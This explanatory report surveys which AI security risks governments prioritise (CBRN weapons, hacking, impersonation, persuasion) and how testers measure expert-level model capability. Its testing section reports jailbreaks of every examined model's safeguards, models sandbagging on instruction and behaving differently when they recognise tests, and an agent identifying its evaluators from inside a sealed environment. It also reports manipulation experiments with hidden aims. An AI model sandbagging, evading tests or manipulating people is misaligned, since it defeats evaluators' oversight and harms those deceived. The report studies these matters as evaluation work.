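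The result also depends on which documents the table includes. Five of the nine are American, and New York's law largely follows California's. Counting the two laws as one would lower several totals but leave the order unchanged. If the table used the British institute's research programme instead of the announcement, loss of control would gain a tick and tie with biological and chemical weapons.

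Replacing China's framework with its official white paper on arms control would have a larger effect. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the white paper warns about AI and dual-use chemicals but does not address AI's role in other CBRN threats or in hacking. The newsletter also covers a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts loss of control as a risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because the authors think it unlikely in the near term. A tick therefore shows that officials have named a danger but gives little indication of how likely they think it is.

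Other summaries of official concern put the same domains first. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identifies CBRN threats and cyberattacks as the types of extreme misuse that most worry governments and companies. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that the British and American government testing institutes treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

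Military use has no ticks because these documents mostly concern commercial developers, and governments deal with their own armed forces elsewhere. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Trump's Memorandum 11 covers military AI in the United States, and China raises the subject at the United Nations. Critical infrastructure scores low because officials usually treat it as a target of hacking, so they seldom list it separately.

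### Why the same domains lead

The scale of the possible harm is part of the explanation. The EU's code lists six features that contribute to a systemic risk: the risk grows with a model's abilities, grows with the number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people injure many. An engineered epidemic could have all six. A computer worm could have most, though engineers can usually restore the machines. Poison gas does not pass from victim to victim, so on these criteria chemical weapons should rank below biological ones.

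The scarcity of experts also helps explain why manipulation ranks below hacking and biology. Persuasion is a more common skill than finding flaws in well-defended software or working safely with dangerous pathogens. Governments and campaigns that want to manipulate the public can already hire people who are good at it.

Governments probably name hacking most often because software is easy to copy and use. A model can produce an attack as code that is ready to run, but someone who gets advice on a biological or chemical weapon still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. A nuclear weapon needs material that only large industrial plants can make. Among hacking and these weapons, governments more often name the domains that leave less physical work for a person to do.

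Existing treaties and agencies also help explain which domains governments name. Governments grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together long before chatbots became a concern. They agreed treaties on nuclear weapons in 1968, biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every state to keep all three from terrorists and other non-state groups. Ministries therefore already had specialists, budgets and legal duties for each. This history probably explains why governments give chemical weapons the same prominence as biological ones.

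Officials also know how to regulate these dangers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government set hazard levels for AI models, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels laboratories use for pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

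This explanation does not fully account for loss of control, which ranks high without a treaty or a long-established agency. Political leaders have adopted this concern from AI researchers. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and the idea had appeared in Biden's order almost three years earlier.

Inherited categories can also leave gaps. A commentary in TIME argues that safety systems built to detect only the most apocalyptic threats will miss more likely ones, such as chemical attacks and bombings with ordinary explosives. Terrorists use explosives far more often than any CBRN weapon, yet explosives rarely appear in official lists of AI dangers. One reason to rank them lower is that the skill is already widespread, so an AI system adds less. But the commentary warns that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be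 rehearsing for a biological one. If so, governments that ignore the smaller plots would miss an early warning of the larger ones.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

All five documents with a tick for nuclear and radiological weapons list them alongside chemical and biological ones. When officials choose their own examples instead of using this standard group, they often omit nuclear weapons. The British announcement, the White House accord and the *International AI Safety Report* all name biological and chemical threats but not nuclear ones. A European Commission press release about its code, as quoted by ASIS International, likewise gave chemical or biological weapons and loss of control as its examples of systemic risk.

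Drafters have good reasons to keep nuclear weapons on a formal list. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people within a day, and many modern weapons are far more powerful, so even a tiny increase in the chance of a nuclear attack matters. Listing them also has almost no downside, whereas if they were left out, a company might think it need not tell anyone that its model could provide alarming information about them.

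The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive and fairly conspicuous plants can produce. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs. More than 80% of that went to the two sites that made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

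Designing a nuclear bomb was never easy, but the necessary knowledge has been available to capable outsiders for decades. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked a few young physicists with no background in weapons to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. Within about three years, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to obtain uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to track.

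Some invented figures show how the difficulty of obtaining bomb material limits the risk AI could add. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of making a working bomb. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If an AI system raises that 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold to 1 in 20,000, a serious increase given the possible death toll. But better guarding that made the group five times less likely to obtain the material would cancel the increase.

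Expert advice from AI could save time for a government that has enrichment plants or a stock of nuclear material but too few specialists, because such a state has already overcome the main barrier. AI is therefore more likely to speed up an existing national programme than to help a terrorist group build a bomb. In biology, by contrast, officials usually worry about what a small group might do with expert help.

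Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives. Suitable material is easier to find than fuel for a nuclear bomb because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Since 1993, states have reported to the IAEA more than 4,000 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise outside proper control. The agency connects only about 350 of them with trafficking or malicious use.

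Spreading radioactive material takes so little expertise that an AI system would add little to a person's ability to do it. It has even happened by accident. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it contained. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities examined more than 100,000. A deliberate attack would probably do most of its damage through evacuation, cleaning and fear, so it might pass California's billion-dollar threshold without killing or seriously injuring anywhere near 50 people.

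AI could also affect decisions about using the weapons that states already have, a danger that would exist even if no AI system could help build a bomb. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Very little public evidence exists about frontier models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret since the 1940s, even when a private citizen works it out independently. A company's own staff therefore cannot freely write a hard test, and nobody can publish the answers. Specialists with security clearances have to do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 but has not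 published the scores.

In August 2025, the two organisations released early test results for a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, such as questions about power stations or medicine. The filter was right 96% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the underlying model could help a weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists includes nuclear and radiological proliferation among the dangers that AI may make worse, but its briefing offers no test results. People without clearance have to judge the nuclear risk mostly from the history of nuclear material, which gives some reassurance about terrorists and much less about states.

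## How do these risks differ from worries about automation and misinformation?

Automation can hurt people without anyone misusing the technology, as when a company buys software that does part of its employees' work and then hires fewer people. Misinformation does harm by leading people to believe false things, whether someone meant to mislead them or a chatbot made a mistake. The security risks on governments' lists don't depend on an employer adopting AI or on anyone being misled. One person using a model that hacks as well as an expert could damage a hospital whose patients and staff have never used AI.

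| | Dangerous expert-level skill | Automation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm arises | Someone uses the skill to attack, or the system acts outside its limits | Employers need less human labour, or people lose skills they stop practising | People believe false claims or stop trusting true ones |
| Timing | Often sudden | Builds up over years | A single fake spreads in hours, but trust erodes over years |
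| Needs an attacker? | Usually, except in accidents and loss of control | No | Often, though honest errors spread too |
| People one act can hurt | From one company's customers to, at worst, millions | Usually one employer's staff | One victim of fraud, or a large audience slightly |
| Who is responsible | Intelligence, defence and health agencies, AI testing institutes | Labour, education and welfare ministries | Media and election regulators, online platforms, police |
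| Remedies | Tests before release, limits on access, software repairs, emergency plans | Retraining, income support, changes in teaching | Labels, proof of origin, public education, removal of fakes |

Slow harms are hard to attribute to AI even when they are large. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by mostly Chinese contributors with some from Europe and elsewhere, cites a Bank of Korea study of young workers. Employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties in the same industries rose. Even with four years of national data, the bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. After a cyberattack, investigators may disagree about who was responsible, but it is clear that an attack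 took place.

Slow harms can still be large. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event ruins humanity's prospects, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms lead to the same result. Speed matters mainly because it determines what a government can still do once the harm is visible.

### One skill at two speeds

In March 2025, Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He was thinking of cyberattacks, but the same announcement would also make programmers worry about their jobs.

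Suppose a company employs 1,000 programmers, of whom 8% leave each year, and the new model lets it stop replacing them. It would have 920 programmers after one year, about 779 after three and about 659 after five. The company would not have to dismiss anyone, but graduates would find fewer openings. A government that watched the employment figures would have several years to pay for retraining.

Now suppose someone uses the same model to check a piece of free software that 10,000 organisations use, and it finds an exploitable flaw in an afternoon. All 10,000 are vulnerable at once, and each stays vulnerable until it installs a fix. If the software's maintainers find the flaw first, they can publish a fix before anyone attacks, but if a criminal finds it first, the organisations may not learn of it until their systems fail.

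The difference in speed comes from what each user needs from the model. An employer has to reorganise its staff, check the model's work and accept liability for its mistakes. A bank could not run on software that failed one time in a hundred. An attacker can use a model that succeeds only that often, if failures use few resources and go unnoticed. A model may therefore become dangerous as a hacking tool before it is reliable enough to replace many programmers.

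These problems also need separate remedies. Retraining displaced programmers doesn't fix security flaws in software. Limiting a model to vetted companies may keep it from criminals, but those companies are the employers most likely to replace staff with it.

### Impersonation

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. A fraudster who calls in the voice of a finance director needs no knowledge of finance, so in this case the imitation is itself the harmful skill.

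The FBI began counting such crimes separately in its report for 2025. The bureau received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint and roughly 4% of the online crime losses Americans reported. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related total. Older adults lost $352 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

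These figures cover every use of AI in fraud, including fake profiles and documents as well as cloned voices. The FBI warned that they might be too low, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that embarrassment keeps many victims from reporting fraud. Victims may also be wrong about whether AI was involved, since a good clone and a good human mimic sound alike over the phone. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) separately reported $797.9 million in losses from people posing as government officials in 2025. That total includes every method of impersonation, most of which need no AI.

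People can use AI impersonation for theft, espionage or political mischief. In February 2025, callers using an apparent clone of Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice asked wealthy business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later froze. That summer, according to a State Department cable, someone used AI to imitate US secretary of state Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

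The World Internet Conference report describes a campaign that the FBI has recorded since April 2025, in which attackers pose as senior American officials with the help of AI-generated voices. They build trust, then try to get into the target's accounts or obtain sensitive information or money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform removed it after people reported it.

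Crosetto's impersonators used the defence minister's voice to seek money, and a bank could have stopped them by delaying the payment. Rubio's impersonator, by contrast, approached people who handle state secrets. Whether an impersonation is a security matter depends on what the deceived person controls and has little to do with how convincing the fake is. A mediocre voice clone used to get a password from an official may do more damage to a country than a perfect one used to steal a pensioner's savings.

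Most AI impersonation is fraud. The AI-related losses that the FBI counted in 2025 came from more than 22,000 complaints, and their total was below the billion dollars that California sets as its threshold for catastrophic risk from a single incident. The losses matter a great deal to the victims and the police, but each act hurts few people, and fairly simple defences help, such as a family agreeing on a password or an employee calling the director back on a known number.

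The American government has mostly treated such fraud as a matter for law enforcement. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) cites a recent executive order on cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres, which is separate from the June 2026 order on frontier models. This division makes sense for ordinary theft, but using AI to impersonate an official concerns both the police, who can look for the impostor, and security agencies, whose job is to protect the accounts of ministers and generals.

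### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that tried to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

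Across versions of the experiment, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than short written messages from the same models. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

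The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person, which many people expect to be how AI persuades, added less than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy did not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

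Training one small open-weight model to choose its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A campaign or foreign government would therefore not need a leading company's best system, and limiting access to frontier models would do little to stop it.

To measure actions rather than survey opinions, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. They tested newer models on 14,779 British adults. People who talked with a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who chatted with AI about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

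The petition results are less alarming than they look, because the models mostly got people to act on views they already held. The additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters, while opinions changed mostly among opponents and undecided people. The versions of the models that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the researchers paid the participants.

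*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering topics beyond politics. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden aim, such as promoting a risky investment fund or a particular food supplement. They told some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques and gave others only the aim. A comparison group read one-sided information on cards instead.

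In the political conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained a technique such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% from the model without those instructions. Yet the manipulative version was not significantly better at changing political beliefs or winning support for a petition. On investments, it was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the printed cards to strengthen people's beliefs. Results also differed between India and the other two countries. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on people.

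### Is persuasion a security risk?

These experiments show a general effect on opinion and, less certainly, on action, but not that AI lets one person do sudden, severe damage. The participants had agreed to talk to a model for several minutes, and getting an uninterested public to do that is much harder than writing the arguments. The *International AI Safety Report* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside laboratories or worked better there than human efforts. About 1% of the material flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

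If a campaign persuaded 2% of an electorate to hold such a conversation with an AI model, and each person moved by 10 points, average opinion would shift by 0.2 points. If 40% of the change lasted a month, 0.08 points would remain. This could matter in a very close election, but a rival campaign could use the same models to push opinion back. Cyberattacks do not cancel out in this way, because sabotaging another country's power stations does not repair a country's own.

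Persuasion comes closer to a security risk when it is aimed at a few people whose decisions matter. The *International AI Safety Report* lists an experiment in which an AI system tried to lead 108 people into errors as they worked through realistic tasks with long documents. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. A few such errors could cause trouble if the person were checking an intelligence report or the settings of a water plant. The result is suggestive at most, because the experiment was small and had no human saboteur for comparison, but it bears more directly on security than thousands of petition signatures do.

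The remedies for mass persuasion also look different from those for hacking. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen participants read a general warning before a model tried to change their views, and concludes that the warning helps. Labels have done less well. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers still missed the videos.

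### Why the EU lists manipulation and the 2026 US order does not

The EU lists manipulation because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A model can therefore fall under the rules because of its effects on voters or consumers, even if it causes no physical damage or network failure. Akbulut and colleagues explain that another part of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not cover honest argument, however effective.

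President Trump's June 2026 order has a narrower purpose. The Biometric Update article *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes it as a national security and cybersecurity measure that adds no general protections for consumers, privacy or civil rights. Its main tool, early access, helps companies repair their software, but access to a persuasive chatbot a month before its release would not make voters harder to persuade.

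Free speech is probably another reason, though the order does not mention it. American constitutional law protects most political persuasion, including much that is false. On his first day back in office, Trump signed a separate order that accused the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. Asking the National Security Agency to decide in secret which models are too persuasive would have been hard to reconcile with that position, and it would also have worried many of Trump's opponents.

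The European approach covers a harm that the American one leaves out, but it is much harder to apply. A tester can check whether a model broke into a computer, but Google DeepMind needed thousands of volunteers to find out whether a model manipulated people. Because its researchers could not ethically do the volunteers real harm, they had to use small changes of mind as a proxy for significant harm.

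### Does the focus on security crowd out everyday harms?

Critics of the security focus point to harms that have already happened. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on software that scored applicants for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The case involved no attacker and no especially skilled software, so a test for expert-level hacking would not have found the problem.

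Discrimination of this kind, constant surveillance and unreliable automated decisions get less attention partly because they are hard to picture. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people can easily imagine and describe a catastrophe, while harm that builds up through daily use is hard to notice and to trace to its cause. The British testing institute and the *International AI Safety Report* have both narrowed their stated scope to exclude bias.

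Courts, data protection authorities and equality regulators still handle these harms despite the two changes, and the EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But official attention and money are limited. According to Biometric Update, the June 2026 order gave several federal agencies new work on hacking but gave people harmed by AI no new enforceable rights.

A sharper criticism is that security arguments make AI less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military and critical systems. They compare this with the early nuclear industry. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, proposed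 an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that elected governments should decide how much risk was acceptable and that engineers should only supply the estimates.

No government has agreed a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have set their own standards in its absence, and they reject the claim that a system is safe enough for defence if it performs as well as an average person. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A targeting system might make as few mistakes as a trained officer but make them all within a few hours, after an enemy discovers how to trigger them.

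Trump's Memorandum 11, issued the year after their paper, supports the criticism somewhat by emphasising rapid adoption, though it keeps some technical requirements. It is hard to establish whether safety standards have fallen in practice, because records of how military AI fails are mostly secret. Still, the argument should trouble even people who care only about national security, since an enemy can exploit an unreliable model inside a power grid or a command centre.

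### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for focusing on slower harms in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because businesses, laws and habits had to change first. They argue that if AI follows the same path, discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than sudden catastrophe. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, and they doubt that restricting access to models will work for long.

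The speed of AI progress since then doesn't refute this view, because the view is as much about how fast people adopt AI as about how capable AI is. The view is weakest when applied to attackers. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal who attacks it needs only a subscription or a downloaded model. Slow adoption can even make things worse, because the hospital may also be slow to use AI to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders already cope with constant automated attacks and will get better tools too. Their answer is more convincing for hacking than for an engineered disease, because a software update can't stop a disease.

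### Why rare disasters may need their own institutions

People who defend the focus on security usually accept that everyday harms are real and more frequent, but they argue that institutions designed for frequent harms learn from experience. The FBI can study 22,364 complaints, warn the public about the latest trick, and see the following year whether losses fell. An agency responsible for preventing an engineered epidemic has no such record, and the first case it could learn from might kill millions.

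Suppose one danger kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Their expected death tolls are the same, but there is a 97% chance that the larger disaster will not happen within thirty years. A minister who moved money from preventing it to preventing the yearly deaths would almost certainly leave office with better results to show. A separate body with its own budget and staff makes it easier to resist the temptation to shift that money, and it can employ specialists with security clearances whom a consumer regulator would rarely need.

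The World Internet Conference report similarly sorts risks by urgency and possible consequences. It recommends responding quickly to frequent, local harms such as fraud, and monitoring gradual ones, such as changes in employment, over the long term. For harms that could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing AI systems before release and having a way to shut them down afterwards. Mitre urged the Senate to have plans ready for events such as loss of control, since officials would have little time to write them once one began.

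Having separate institutions still leaves open how to divide resources between them. Starr distinguished the risk of a single event that kills many people from the yearly risk to each individual, and observed that democracies consider both. The case for security agencies rests mainly on the danger of mass death, while the Dutch parents' complaint concerns what a state may do to one family. A government that counted only mass casualties would have found nothing wrong with the benefits software, but relying only on complaints would give it no reason to prepare for an epidemic until people started dying.

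## How do testers decide that a model has reached expert skill?

Testers need to know whether an AI model could help people engineer an epidemic before one happens, so they measure related skills on harmless tasks. They then compare the results with what people can do and judge whether the model needs extra precautions.

### From a feared attack to a score

Testing starts with a description of the attack and of who might carry it out. For example, a criminal with little training might shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. Testers would split this attack into tasks, such as finding a flaw in the hospital's software, breaking in, and reaching the machines that hold patient records. A model that can do only the first task is much less dangerous than one that can do them all in sequence.

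Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they use safe stand-ins that require the same skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", networks of computers that imitate a target. A model makes progress by finding "flags", short pieces of text that mark each stage of the attack. In biology, a tester can use a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one. Results are less reliable when the stand-in differs from the real target. For example, an imitation hospital may lack the security staff who would notice a real intruder.

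Testers also need to know how well people do the same work. AISI gave its science questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For hacking tasks, specialists instead estimate how much experience a person would need to complete each one. "Expert-level" tasks are those estimated to require at least ten years of experience, so a model that solves one has not necessarily outscored any actual hacker.

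Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A model that fails at a task in a single reply may succeed when given a search engine, somewhere to run code, and several hours. Software called a scaffold supplies these tools and organises the work. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised the model's hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as much computing, measured in text processed, as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate.

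A computer can grade a hacking task by checking whether the model found the flag, but laboratory instructions are harder to grade. AISI has other language models score them from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It has also confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the instructions work. AISI usually runs each task ten times and reports the average, but a low average can make a model seem safer than it is. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

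### Comparing the score with a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or government requires extra precautions. Companies usually define theirs in words rather than test scores. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches one threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, the measured help doesn't shrink as search engines add AI. No test score automatically counts as "meaningful help", so someone at the company has to decide whether a model provides it.

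In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Anthropic offers this model to approved organisations with looser safeguards for biology and hacking. In one trial, specialists used it on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the trial's results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

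In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. The complaint is fair, because a company could commit beforehand to the combination of results that would count. A single number would be hard to defend, since feasibility and time saved can support different conclusions.

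### Questions, practical tasks and trials

Question sets are a cheap and quick way to test a model. AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. A high score shows that a model can supply knowledge, but not that anyone could use it. AISI writes in a summary of its findings that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient".

A practical task requires the model to do the work itself. In hacking, success can come close to proving the danger, because breaking into a realistic copy of a network takes much the same skill as breaking into the original. Failure proves less, since the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more attempts. Most practical tasks in biology cover only the work that can be done on a computer. AISI found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but had trouble assembling them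 into a complete design, and someone would still have to make even a perfect design.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either the model or only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do. In an AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses as those using only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, not 47%. The study tested whether people could write the instructions, which is easier than carrying them out.

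Trials come closest to measuring the change in real risk, but they are slow and expensive, and many are too small to settle the question. Suppose researchers put 75 novices in each group. Four succeed without AI and eight succeed with it, which gives success rates of 5.3% and 10.7%. The difference is 5.3 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by luck if the researchers repeated the trial, is

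*√(0.053 × 0.947 / 75 + 0.107 × 0.893 / 75) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about −3.3 to +14.0 points. It includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant and the researchers cannot tell a doubling of success from no effect. But it also includes an increase of 14 points, which would make success more than three times as common, so the result is not proof of safety.

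With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about +1.0 to +9.7 points, which excludes zero. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from this starting point. Finding that many volunteers and enough laboratory space may take longer than the developer needs to release its next model.

### Who does the testing

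In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting of results and left out some frontier developers. CAISI also examines foreign models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified hacking test that Trump's 2026 order created.

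AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. It sometimes gets access to models before release, but it often cannot retrain them to see what further abilities emerge. It warns that it may underestimate the most a model can do.

AI companies have the fullest access to their own models. They can retrain a model, remove its refusals and run it for as long as they like. But they lose money if a bad result delays a release, so outside testers are a useful check. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, AISI, Frontier Design and METR all tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. METR is a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

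### The UK institute's results

AISI's latest full trends report, from December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. It does not identify the models or their developers.

| Skill | Human comparison | Earlier result | Best result by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Experts scored 38% | 40% below the experts in 2022 | 60% above the experts |
| Chemistry questions | Experts scored 48% | – | Behind biology but catching up fast |
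| Advice on biology experiments that go wrong | Experts scored 44% | First model to beat the experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts |
| Advice based on laboratory photographs | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Far below the experts until 2025 | Above the experts |
| Apprentice-level hacking | Needs 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% success |
| Expert-level hacking | Needs at least 10 years' experience | No task completed before 2025 | First model to complete any |
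| Software tasks | Take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success |
| Simplified steps towards self-copying | None | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% success |

The percentages by which models outscored the experts are relative. The experts scored 38% in biology, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, which means the best model still missed about 39% of the marks. The experts' scores are low because AISI designed the questions to be difficult.

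The evidence that models outperform experts is strongest in biology and chemistry, because AISI tested people and models on the same questions. In hacking, models started from a lower level but improved faster. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would need, and the length of task that a model could complete half the time was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year.

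The institute tests safeguards separately from skill. It has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has examined, though some took much more effort than others. With two leading models released six months apart, its specialists took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the other's. They found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted such attacks.

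Some of these results were out of date within months. In the December report, models usually failed at the second and third of nine stages in one simulated attack. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step simulations. AISI also found that the doubling time for hacking tasks had shortened to a few months.

### When scores are too low

A tester who limits how long a model can work may underestimate its skill. AISI reported in 2026 that raising its caps on computing power changed which tasks models could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. An attacker with a large budget could use more computing power than the tester's cap allows.

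Errors in a test can also make models look less skilled than they are. The research organisation Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test, and models' scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, so the errors affected estimates of each model's skill more than comparisons between models.

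More troubling, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which is called "sandbagging". AISI confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases models recognized the test and acted differently. The search could have missed sandbagging that the models didn't write about. It may also be getting easier for models to tell a test from real use. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent that worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a sealed test environment, despite precautions.

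A test also stops measuring improvement once a model gets everything right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A successor could be much better at hacking and get the same score.

### When scores are too high

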